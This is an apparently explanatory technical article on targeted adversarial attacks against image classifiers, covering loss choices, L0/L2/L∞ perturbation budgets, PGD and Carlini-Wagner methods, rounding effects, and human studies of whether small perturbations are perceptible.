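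The target logit's advantage depended on the source models and the target class. When the attacker used several source models, some of them similar in design to the model under test, the two losses had almost equal success rates after 100 iterations, at 87.7 and 88.1 per cent. Cross-entropy did better when the target was the class that the model already ranked second (89.9 against 83.8 per cent), but the target logit did better when the target was the lowest-ranked class (52.8 against 25.1 per cent).

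Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the constant gradient, but this cannot fully explain it, because their attacks rescale each gradient to a standard length and then use only its sign. A gradient a thousand times smaller would produce the same step, unless rounding had turned some entries into zeros. The losses also differ in the direction of their gradients. Cross-entropy lowers the rival logits as well as raising the target's. The margin loss does too, and it also transferred consistently worse than the target logit in their tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that lowering the rivals interferes with raising the target.

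Later results complicate that suggestion. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits of 50 adversarial examples during the attack. Under cross-entropy, the target's lead over the other classes grew quickly in the first few iterations. Under the target-logit loss, the lead kept growing, but the logits of other classes also rose considerably. The paper argues that the lead is what helps an example transfer, and it returns to cross-entropy with the logits divided by a constant, much as Carlini and Wagner did for distilled networks. For example, dividing the logits (0, 0, 10) by 5 lowers p(t) from 0.9999 to 0.79, which leaves a derivative of about −0.04.

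Weng and colleagues compared these versions on sixteen models. With ResNet-50 as the source, the target-logit loss succeeded 34.8 per cent of the time on average, and cross-entropy with logits divided by 5 succeeded 37.3 per cent of the time. Their own version, which computes a divisor for each image from the spread of its logits and how far the largest logit exceeds the mean, succeeded 37.8 per cent of the time. Cross-entropy also lowers the other classes' logits, so lowering them cannot always be harmful. But the gains are small, and with one of the attack techniques they tested, their version did slightly worse than the plain target logit.

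The target-logit loss is still common. Su and colleagues used it in their 2025 attack, which runs for up to 1,000 iterations. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), which works with aerial and satellite images, combines a logit loss with a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still lists vanishing gradients as a difficulty specific to targeted transfer. The 2026 review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* lists both the target logit and the rescaled versions as current objectives.

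Outside transfer research, the choice of loss varies. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), which studies systems that pool the predictions of several models, uses the margin loss for its white-box attack because it proved stronger than cross-entropy. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses cross-entropy toward t. Its method compares the scores of 50 candidate perturbations at a time and never computes a gradient of the model, so vanishing gradients don't affect it.

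## The perturbation budget

An attacker who can change a picture without limit can immediately lower any of these losses. For example, the attacker can subtract the cat photograph x from a photograph of an ostrich, value by value, and use the difference as δ. Then x + δ is the ostrich photograph, and all its values lie between 0 and 1. The attack technically succeeds because the model outputs "ostrich", but the model has correctly recognised what the picture shows.

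The perturbation budget ε excludes that solution. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry et al., 2017) treats the set of allowed perturbations as a formal statement of the attacker's power, so a claim that a model is robust is always relative to such a set. For images, the set is nearly always a norm ball. Researchers want it to contain only pictures that still look like x, although a norm is at best a rough guide to what people notice.

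### Three norms

Three norms are in common use:

‖δ‖₀ = the number of entries of δ that are not zero

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|

An L0 budget of 100 lets the attacker change any 100 values by as much as the valid range allows. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so a pixel counts once whether one or all three of its colour values change. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) note in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* that L0 is not strictly a norm. Doubling a perturbation should double its norm, but it leaves the L0 count unchanged.

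An L2 budget limits the total length of δ, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. An L∞ budget limits the size of each change separately, but not how many values change.

One level on the scale from 0 to 255 is 1/255, or about 0.0039, on the scale from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets every value change by up to eight levels in either direction, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

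If all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image move by the full 8/255, the L2 norm of the perturbation is

√(150,528 × (8/255)²) ≈ 388 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2

The same image gives very different figures for other changes:

| Change | Values changed (L0) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by one grey level | 150,528 | 1.5 | 0.004 |
| Every value by eight grey levels | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
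| A square of 7 by 7 pixels from black to white | 147 | 12.1 | 1 |
| The whole picture from black to white | 150,528 | 388 | 1 |

Any perturbation within the L∞ budget of 8/255 is also within an L2 budget of 12.2, but the reverse is not always true. The white square has about the same L2 norm as the faint change to the whole picture, but it exceeds the L∞ limit by a factor of 32. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model trained to withstand dense changes may be much weaker against sparse ones, which the usual benchmarks do not cover.

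Comparing budgets between papers requires checking their units. The distortion of 0.006508 for the ostrich images is an L2 norm divided by √n, so on an image of 150,528 values it would correspond to an L2 norm of about 2.5. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used an L∞ budget of 0.007 for a picture of a panda and described it as one grey level. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be almost two grey levels, but the network rescaled the pixel values first.

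They also argued for L∞ on the grounds that an 8-bit image has already lost all detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier should give the same output when every value changes by less than that. This supports a budget of less than one grey level, but not the 8/255 that researchers use for other reasons, including convenience. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best.

### A linear cat and ostrich

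A linear version of the toy model shows how the budget decides whether an attack can succeed. Leave out the dog class and the limits at 0 and 1, and suppose that the cat and ostrich logits are both weighted sums of the pixel values. The cat logit starts 3 above the ostrich logit, and a perturbation changes this margin to

margin = 3 − (w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ)

where wᵢ is the amount by which the ostrich weight for value i exceeds the cat weight. Let every wᵢ be either +0.001 or −0.001. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero.

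Under an L∞ budget the best perturbation again shifts every value by ε, with the same sign as its weight. At 8/255 it moves the margin by

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.72

which is more than 3, so the model outputs "ostrich". At 4/255 the best perturbation moves the margin by 2.36 and the model still outputs "cat". The threshold is 3/150.528, or about 5.1/255.

If the attacker picks the direction of each 8/255 shift at random, the margin typically moves by √n × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 0.012. The best perturbation moves it 388 times as far.

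The threshold falls as the number of pixel values grows. If the picture had 448 by 448 pixels and the weights kept their size, the threshold would drop from 5.1 grey levels to 1.3. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a real linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. A perturbation budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent.

To close the gap, a perturbation needs an L2 norm of at least 3/0.388, or about 7.7, where 0.388 is the L2 norm of the weights. Under the L0 norm, an attacker can move each value across the whole range from 0 to 1, but this gains at most 0.001 per value. The attacker must therefore change at least 3,000 values, about 2 per cent of the total.

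*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted how many linear pieces a deep network has along a line leading away from an image. It found more pieces in the direction of the gradient attack than in random directions, and it concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples. The result rules out a single linear piece that contains both the image and its adversarial version. But many pieces with similar slopes would behave almost like one, so the count alone does not show how far off the linear estimate is.

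### Fixing the budget or fixing success

Instead of setting ε in advance and minimising the loss, an attacker can insist on success and look for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖

subject to: the model outputs t, and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, calls the two kinds fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. It describes the minimum-norm problem as harder, because the attacker has to find an adversarial example and also make the perturbation as small as possible.

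Carlini and Wagner replace the condition "the model outputs t" with f(x + δ) ≤ 0, where f is a surrogate loss such as the margin loss, and then move it into the quantity to be minimised:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

subject to: x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

The constant c > 0 sets the trade-off between the two terms. Lowering f by 1 offsets an increase of up to c in the norm. When c is close to zero, no reduction in f can offset the increase in the norm, so the best δ is zero.

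Suppose δ* minimises the sum for some c. Any perturbation with a smaller norm must have a higher f, because otherwise its sum would be below the minimum. So δ* is the smallest perturbation that reaches its value of f. If that value is exactly zero, δ* also solves the original problem, and the attacker only has to search for the right c.

If the linear example uses the squared L2 norm, as Carlini and Wagner do in their L2 attack, and f is the margin clipped at zero, the best perturbation grows in proportion to c until c reaches about 40. At that point, the perturbation's L2 norm is 7.7 and the gap closes. Larger values of c give the same perturbation, because f is already zero and more distortion would only increase the objective.

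A larger c would be harmless if gradient descent always found the true minimum, but on a neural network it does not. Carlini and Wagner report that with a large c, the early steps lower f without limiting the distance, so the search ends at a needlessly large perturbation. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though less efficiently. They therefore use the smallest c that succeeds. In 70 per cent of cases, the resulting distance was within 5 per cent of the best they found for any c, and in 98 per cent it was within 30 per cent.

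The penalty form works badly with L∞ because the norm depends only on the largest entry of δ. Gradient descent shrinks that entry while another grows past it, and then the two swap roles. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every entry that exceeds a threshold τ, and they lower τ by 10% each time all the entries are below it.

### Szegedy's "minimum c"

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, put the constant on the other term. With r for the perturbation and l for the target label, they

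minimise over r: c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

subject to: x + r ∈ [0,1]ᵐ

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for "the minimum c>0" at which the resulting perturbation r makes the classifier output the target label l. Taken literally, "minimum" should be "maximum", because c is the weight on the size of r in the paper's formula, so a smaller c permits a larger perturbation.

A short proof confirms it. Let r₁ be the best perturbation at a price c₁ and r₂ the best at a higher price c₂. Since each is best at its own price,

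c₁|r₁| + loss₁ ≤ c₁|r₂| + loss₂

c₂|r₂| + loss₂ ≤ c₂|r₁| + loss₁

Adding the two lines cancels the losses and leaves (c₂ − c₁)(|r₂| − |r₁|) ≤ 0. Since c₂ > c₁, it follows that |r₂| ≤ |r₁|, so raising c never increases the distortion. The smallest distortion therefore comes from the largest c for which the attack still succeeds.

The linear example gives concrete numbers. With cross-entropy toward ostrich as the loss and the squared L2 norm as the distortion:

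| c | L2 norm of the best perturbation | Grey levels per value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | Cat |
| 0.0125 | 7.7 | 5.1 | On the boundary |
| 0.001 | 14.3 | 9.4 | Ostrich |

Every c below about 0.0125 succeeds, so there is no smallest one, and the perturbation keeps growing as c approaches zero.

Dividing the objective by c turns it into |r| + (1/c) · loss. The factor 1/c plays the same role as Carlini and Wagner's constant, and its minimum is the right choice, which is probably where the slip came from. Szegedy and colleagues report small distortions, so they presumably ran the search in the right direction. Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem in their description of the method by asking only for the c that gives the closest adversarial example.

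The original formula writes |r| without a subscript, and later papers also disagree about which norm it means. Carlini and Wagner read it as the squared L2 norm, while Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues read it as L∞ in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016). The problem that the formula approximates uses L2. Szegedy and colleagues add that the method would be exact if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss generally is not.

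### Success rates and distances

A fixed-budget attack gives a success rate, which is the share of images for which it reached the target t within ε. A minimum-norm attack produces a distance for each image. The distances contain more information because they give the success rate at any budget, as the share of images whose distance is at most that budget. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) argues for minimum-norm attacks mainly because one run covers every budget. With a fixed-budget attack, the tester has to repeat the run at each budget of interest, as researchers have done for Segment Anything.

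Comparing two models at a single budget can be misleading, because the ranking may change with the budget. Suppose someone attacks five images on each of two models. On model A, the smallest successful change is 5 grey levels for every image. On model B, it is 2, 2, 2, 12 and 12. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeds on none of the images on A and three on B, so A looks more robust. At 8/255, it succeeds on all five on A and still only three on B, so B looks more robust.

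The rankings of real models also change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues varied the budget for published defences, which researchers usually rank at one standard value. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and on ImageNet all ten models moved by at least two places in the L∞ ranking. Scionis and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε instead. They tested untargeted attacks, but the same argument applies to targeted ones.

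Bastani and colleagues use a budget ε and report both adversarial frequency, the share of images with an adversarial example within ε, and adversarial severity, the average distance to the nearest one for those images only. At 8/255, model A has a frequency of 100 per cent and a severity of 5 grey levels, while model B has a frequency of 60 per cent and a severity of 2 grey levels. Model B fails on fewer images, but its failures require smaller changes on average. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases.

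The phrase "100 per cent success" means different things in the two settings. Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful however much change it needed, so their 100 per cent rates have to be read together with the distances. Average distances can also obscure weaknesses on individual images. The average is 5 grey levels for A and 6 for B, which puts B ahead but doesn't show the three images on which B is weakest.

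### From one gradient step to PGD

The targeted fast gradient step treats the network as if it were linear. Near x, the loss toward t is approximately

L(x + δ, t) ≈ L(x, t) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

where g is the input gradient. This has the same form as the linear margin, so the best perturbation in the L∞ ball moves every value by the full budget against the sign of its gradient entry:

δ = −ε · sign(g)

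A single-step attack needs only one gradient calculation, but the gradient describes the network only near x. Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, searching for any ε that worked on each image. With random targets, the single step succeeded on 2 per cent of images, while repeated smaller steps succeeded on 99 per cent. For untargeted attacks, both methods succeeded every time, at an average L∞ distance of about one grey level.

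Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and projects the result back onto the norm ball after each one. For a target label and an L∞ budget, it runs as follows.

1. **Start.** Set δ to zero, or draw each of its entries at random between −ε and ε.
2. **Gradient.** Compute g, the gradient of L(f(x + δ), t), at the current image x + δ.
3. **Step.** Replace δ with δ − α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
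4. **Projection.** Set any entry of δ above ε to ε, and any entry below −ε to −ε.
5. **Clipping.** Set any value of x + δ above 1 to 1 and any below 0 to 0, and adjust δ to match.
6. **Repeat.** Go back to the gradient calculation until the steps run out or the model outputs t.
7. **Restart.** Begin again from another random δ, and keep the best result.
8. **Round.** Convert x + δ to whole grey levels and check the label again.

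In this example, the budget is eight grey levels, each step is two, δ starts at 0, and the gradient always favours a brighter value. A pixel value of 100 moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. A value of 250 moves to 252, 254 and then 256, which clipping reduces to 255. It stays there, with three levels of the budget unused.

Kurakin and colleagues combine projection and clipping in one formula. They take steps of one grey level, and for a budget of eight levels they take ten steps, two more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the ball.

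For an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, as in the general version of PGD in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022). If ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, the projection multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. Clipping the perturbed image to the range from 0 to 1 afterwards cannot lengthen δ, so the result stays within the budget.

The name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) is slightly imprecise for the L∞ version, which uses only the sign of the gradient, while the standard method in optimisation uses the full gradient. Chen and colleagues point out that the sign step is steepest descent measured in the L∞ norm. They also observe that PGD tends to finish on or near the boundary of the ball, since each step can move outward and only the projection stops it. The size of a PGD perturbation is therefore a poor guide to the smallest one that would have worked.

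Two well-known papers misprint the formula for the repeated step. Mądry and colleagues write the gradient at x instead of at the current image, which would make the attack move in the same direction at every step. Carlini and Wagner start their version from an all-zero image and clip each step instead of the total change. Kurakin and colleagues give the formula without either problem.

### Rounding and the lowest bit

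Gradient methods treat pixel values as continuous, but an image file stores whole grey levels. At a budget of 8/255, rounding x + δ to the nearest level cannot break the L∞ limit, because x and the limits eight levels above and below it are all whole levels. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so a pixel changed by the full budget rounds to a change of eight levels, which exceeds the limit. The attacker has to round toward x instead, to a change of seven levels.

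Rounding can also make a successful attack fail. In the linear example, moving every value by the threshold of 5.1 grey levels succeeds. If each change is rounded down to five levels, the margin moves by only 2.95 and the output returns to "cat". The attacker would have to move at least some values by six levels.

Rounding is a bigger problem for very small perturbations. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack reached random targets with an average L2 norm of 0.96. Spread over the 268,203 values of an Inception image, this is about half a grey level per value, roughly the size of the rounding error. They round every image before counting an attack as successful. If rounding makes the attack fail, they adjust one value at a time until it works again, and they report that this repair never failed.

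They also claim that their L∞ attack can give an ImageNet picture any desired label "by only flipping the lowest bit of each pixel". Flipping the lowest bit, the last binary digit of a stored value, changes the value by one grey level, or 0.0039. Their table reports an average L∞ distance of 0.004 for untargeted attacks, which is consistent with this claim. But the average is 0.006 for random targets and 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels, for the least likely class, so many of the targeted images must have needed a change of two levels or more.

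Even an L∞ budget of one level allows changes that flipping the lowest bit cannot make. A flip can turn 100 into 101 but not into 99, while the budget allows both. In the linear example, flips could therefore move only about half the values in the useful direction. In their introduction, Carlini and Wagner make a weaker claim, that lowest-bit changes can cause Inception v3 to misclassify images, which is easier to believe given the table.

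### When the attack finds nothing

A successful attack proves that an adversarial perturbation exists, because anyone can add δ to the image and check the label, but a failed attack does not prove that none exists. PGD follows the local gradient of a non-convex loss, so it can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. It may also have had too few steps, a bad starting point, or a loss whose gradient vanished, as happened with defensive distillation.

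In the linear example at 4/255, no perturbation within the budget can move the margin by more than 2.36, so none can close a gap of 3. This bound is a proof because it holds for every δ in the ball, whereas a run of PGD tests only the points it visits.

Minimum-norm attacks have the same limitation. The distance they find is an upper bound on the true minimum, so success rates calculated from these distances are lower bounds on the true rates.

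Mądry and colleagues give the best-known argument for trusting PGD anyway. They ran untargeted attacks from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other method using only gradients would do much better, but concede that isolated perturbations with a much higher loss could exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

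Other experiments suggest that restarts still matter. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), a CIFAR-10 model kept 57.4 per cent accuracy under a standard attack. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered this only to 57.2 per cent, but an outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, got 52.9 per cent with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. He used a subset of 1,000 images, for which the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so chance may explain part of the drop but probably not all of it. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three random starts per image raised attack success rates on all four of its datasets, though the models it compared kept the same order of vulnerability.

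A model can also learn to resist one search method without becoming more robust. Bastani and colleagues retrained a digit classifier on adversarial examples generated with Szegedy and colleagues' method. The retrained network was more robust than the original when measured with that method, but not when measured with Bastani and colleagues' own search.

To prove that no perturbation δ in the ball produces t, one can write a network of piecewise linear units as a set of linear equations with yes-or-no variables and use a solver to show that they have no solution. The computation required grows quickly. Gambella and colleagues describe one such approach whose largest test network had only 60 hidden units. They also warn that some versions add conditions that exclude possible solutions, so even if the solver finds that no solution exists, the model may not be safe.

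## Whether a small budget makes a change imperceptible

Researchers usually justify the perturbation budget with an argument about human vision:

1. If the norm of δ is small, people cannot see the difference between x and x + δ.
2. If people cannot see the difference, the correct label is still y.
3. So if the model's output changes anywhere inside the norm ball, the model has made an error.

The conclusion holds only if both premises are true of every perturbation in the ball, including those that no attack would produce. The word "see" is also ambiguous, since a person may fail to notice that someone has altered a picture, or may notice the noise and still recognise the cat. Most experiments test only one of these.

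### Noticing the noise

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each person judged 50 images, which were ten original photographs and copies of each attacked at L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People nearly always missed the smallest changes. At 4/255 they spotted the perturbation more often than not, and at 8/255 they did so over 80 per cent of the time.

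A casual viewer would probably notice less than the participants, who had seen examples of the noise, knew that they were looking for it, and saw each bird five times. Still, untrained people who are looking for the change can usually see it at 8/255, the budget at which researchers most often test robustness. Some researchers check whether people can see a perturbation before calling it imperceptible. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a brain-imaging study, used a pilot experiment to confirm that its small perturbations were below the threshold at which people detect noise.

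No single ε can match that threshold everywhere, because visibility depends on the colour and texture underneath. In *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020) drew three crosses on a pure blue background, changing the red, green or blue value by 0.2. The three changes are the same size in every norm, but they measure 3.04, 17.23 and 76.94 on a scale designed to match perceived colour difference, and one cross is much harder to see than another. People also notice noise more easily in a clear sky than in grass.

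Whether a change is perceptible also depends on how many pixels it alters. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the L∞ norm a "reasonable but arbitrary choice" because the norm does not account for that number.

### Equal distances, different answers

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a small norm guarantees that people still recognise the picture. They made two altered sets of images at about the same distance from the originals, one meant to fool only a neural network and the other to mislead people as well. They asked 399 people to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. Each person saw only originals or only one of the altered sets.

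| Norm and size of change | Images | Correct on originals | Correct on images made to fool the network | Correct on images made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4 to 5 per cent of pixels | MNIST digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team edited each image by hand in a photo editor while checking the network's output. On average, these edits changed slightly fewer pixels than an automatic attack did (4.48 against 4.90 per cent), yet people almost always misread the edited digits and were confident in their wrong answers.

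For the photographs, Sharif and his colleagues combined gradient attacks with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. They raised SSIM to keep a picture recognisable and lowered it to mislead people.

The budgets for the photographs were large. An L∞ change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, and an L2 change of 6, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, averages about 28. Both are more than three times 8/255, so the experiment does not show that people would mislabel anything within that smaller limit. Sharif and colleagues concede that lower thresholds might exclude the misleading pictures, although some genuine attacks might then fail too. They argue that a norm limit alone allows pictures that people misread, even if a particular attack rarely produces them, and stress that they are not calling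 earlier published adversarial examples visible.

### Large changes that people overlook

The norm of a change can also be large when the picture looks almost the same. If the left half of a 224 by 224 colour picture is black and the right half is white, moving the boundary by one pixel changes 224 pixels, or 672 values, from one end of the range to the other. The L∞ norm of this change is 1, the largest possible. Its L2 norm is √672, or about 25.9, more than twice the L2 norm of changing every value by eight grey levels.

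Slightly rotating or shifting a photograph can also produce a large change as measured by Lp norms. Sharif and colleagues measured two published examples, a dog that a network labelled "cat" after a slight transformation and a horse that it labelled "truck". In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the change had an L2 norm of at least 15.83 and an L∞ norm of at least 0.87. An attack restricted to the usual norm balls would not find these images.

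The gap between a small budget and an imperceptible change also affects defences. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models trained to resist L∞ perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and translations, and argues that any single, simply defined type of perturbation is probably not enough.

Norms can even conflict with human judgments of which images are more alike. Goodfellow searched MNIST for the closest pairs of images showing different digits, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. One pair, a 7 and a 9, had an L2 distance of only 3.21. By the L0, L1 and L2 norms (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes), such pairs were closer than a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

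### When the correct label changes

The usual argument treats a changed output as an error because it assumes the correct label stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for perturbations that change the correct label but not the model's output. In one example, they turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, so a model that still outputs "3" is wrong.

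An automatic method for finding such changes took a digit and searched images of other digits for the one closest to it after a small rotation or shift. It then moved the original toward that image within the budget. In a second version, people made the changes by hand. A change counted as successful if more than 70 per cent of human labellers agreed on a new digit.

| Perturbation of MNIST digits | Share that people labelled as a new digit |
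|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L∞ at 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ at 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested the altered digits on a model whose designers had proved that, for 87 per cent of test images, it would keep the original correct label under every L∞ perturbation up to 0.4. The proof was sound, but the label it guarantees is wrong when a perturbation within that limit makes people see a different digit. The model agreed with people on 60 per cent of the digits altered automatically and 12 per cent of those altered by hand.

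This also affects the count of successful targeted attacks. Suppose the true label is 3 and the target is 5, and the attacker finds a perturbation within the budget that turns the drawing into a 5. The usual formula counts this attack as a success, even though the model has classified the altered digit correctly.

These failures arise because the size of the smallest perturbation that would make people give x a different label varies from image to image. If ε is above that size, a model that never changes its output inside the ball must mislabel something. If ε is below it, some changes outside the ball may still fool the model without changing the label people give. Sharif and colleagues consider a separate budget for every image, but this would require an automatic method or a person to set each one.

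It is less clear how far this applies beyond MNIST. A budget of 0.4 is 102 grey levels, which researchers accept for digits because the images are almost entirely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained models to resist large perturbations. They also show photographs in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch at an L2 distance of 19 and a strawberry replaces a hermit crab at 22. However, an L∞ budget of 8/255 does not allow L2 distances that large. For clear photographs at 8/255, it is still reasonable to assume that the correct label stays the same.

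### People and the attacker's target

In all these cases people could see the change. The second premise concerns changes they do not see, or dismiss as noise, and it would be in doubt if such changes altered people's answers. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that adversarial examples that transferred strongly between models had some influence on people's answers when they had only a short time to look. Sharif and colleagues note that the perturbations were larger than usual.

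Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) began with a similar test in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They flashed images at 38 people, covered each with a high-contrast pattern, and asked them to choose between the true class and the attacker's target, such as dog and cat. The perturbation budget was 32 grey levels. As a control, they added the same perturbation upside down, which keeps its size but destroys most of its effect on a network. People chose the target 4 to 9 percentage points more often when the perturbation was upright (95 per cent confidence interval). The difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation.

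Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that this result may arise simply because a perturbation of 32 levels obscures the parts of the picture that distinguish a dog from a cat. In a version without a time limit, error rates were still 13.5 per cent with the real perturbation and 8.9 per cent with the control.

In their later experiments, the budgets were 2 to 16 grey levels and participants could look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph and picked the one that looked more like a named class. In one experiment, the photograph belonged to neither targeted class. One copy was perturbed toward "sheep" and the other toward "chair", and participants had to say which looked more like a sheep. Both copies had been attacked, so general damage to the image cannot explain a preference for one of them.

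People tended to favour the same copy as the networks. They did so 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in one experiment, with 389 participants, and 5 to 7 points more often in two others, with 396 and 389. The bias grew with the budget and appeared for every target class. Partial eta squared, an effect size that compares the bias with the variation between people, was between 0.25 and 0.29, so the bias was consistent across people, though small in absolute terms.

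This is weak evidence against the second premise. The participants had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, neither of a sheep, and neither answer conflicted with what the pictures showed. They did not say that the photograph showed a sheep, whereas the same kind of perturbation changes a network's answer completely.

A shift of a few percentage points could matter for pictures that people already find ambiguous. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) had 40 people classify such pictures, which fell between a duck and a rabbit or between an elephant and a rabbit. If an image divides people evenly, a slight bias would decide the majority's answer, and the correct label was doubtful before the attack.

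Researchers disagree about how much people share a network's errors on stranger images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, report that people can predict the label a machine will give to patterns resembling television static, among other images. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and the answer options. Most of these images were not faint perturbations of photographs, so the dispute has little bearing on perturbations within small norm balls.

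### What a norm ball is good for

One reply is that a norm ball does not have to model human vision, because anyone can compute ‖δ‖ exactly and two laboratories can attack two models under the same limit. Tramèr and colleagues say the broader definition of an adversarial example has "proven difficult to work with" because it requires a person to judge each case.

If a model changes its answer from "cat" to "ostrich" when no pixel value has moved by more than one grey level, it has a defect, and we can say so without a theory of vision. The case for calling a changed answer a defect is much weaker at a budget of 0.4 on handwritten digits, because changing the answer is sometimes correct there and a perfect robustness score would be a sign of a defect.

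A separate security objection, made by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in 2018, is that an attacker often doesn't need to go unseen. For instance, someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter can alter it as visibly as they like if no person checks it. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, likewise complain that publications have mostly studied perturbations unrelated to specific security concerns. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, a personal essay, calls the focus on norms "a kind of streetlight error" and notes that an attacker can go through ordinary images until the model gets one wrong.

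Concealment matters when a person is watching. Sharif and colleagues give the example of airport staff, who can stop someone they notice wearing a disguise. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that low budgets pose the greater risk in systems with human operators, because an operator can often spot an attack at 8/255 and identify why the model failed. A norm ball is therefore a sound way to compare models, but it describes a real attacker's limits only in some settings.

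### Replacing the norm

Assion and colleagues treat an attack as an objective, a set of allowed perturbations and a search method, each of which can be exchanged. The loss toward t can stay as it is while another measure of distance d replaces the norm, so that the budget becomes

d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

**Colour distance.** Bassett and colleagues convert the image to CIELAB, a colour system with one number for lightness and two for hue, in which straight-line distance approximates perceived difference. They add δ there and convert the result back before giving it to the classifier. At each pixel, the constraint is

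√(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²) ≤ ε

where ΔL, Δa and Δb are the changes in the three numbers. A further version replaces ε with ε·w, where w comes from an edge detector. In a smooth sky w is near 0 and the attacker can change almost nothing, while along an edge w is near 1. This constraint is nearly as easy to handle as the L∞ ball. Their printed gradient step has the wrong sign, however.

**Learned perceptual distance.** Here a trained network turns each image into a list of internal features, φ(x), and the constraint is

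‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε

A distance between neural network features can be small when two pictures have similar shapes and textures, even if their pixels do not line up. But there is no simple rule for moving δ back into the set this distance allows, so the attacker usually adds the distance to the loss as a penalty. Adversarial perturbations may also make the distance inaccurate, because a neural network computes it.

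An attacker can limit δ to frequencies that people see poorly. The Fourier transform rewrites δ as a sum of waves, from broad bands to fine ripples. Projection is easy because the attacker only has to transform δ, set the forbidden waves to zero and transform back. Sharif and colleagues discuss a related proposal, which measures how much a perturbation corrupts the image's Fourier transform. They call it a step in the right direction that needs further validation.

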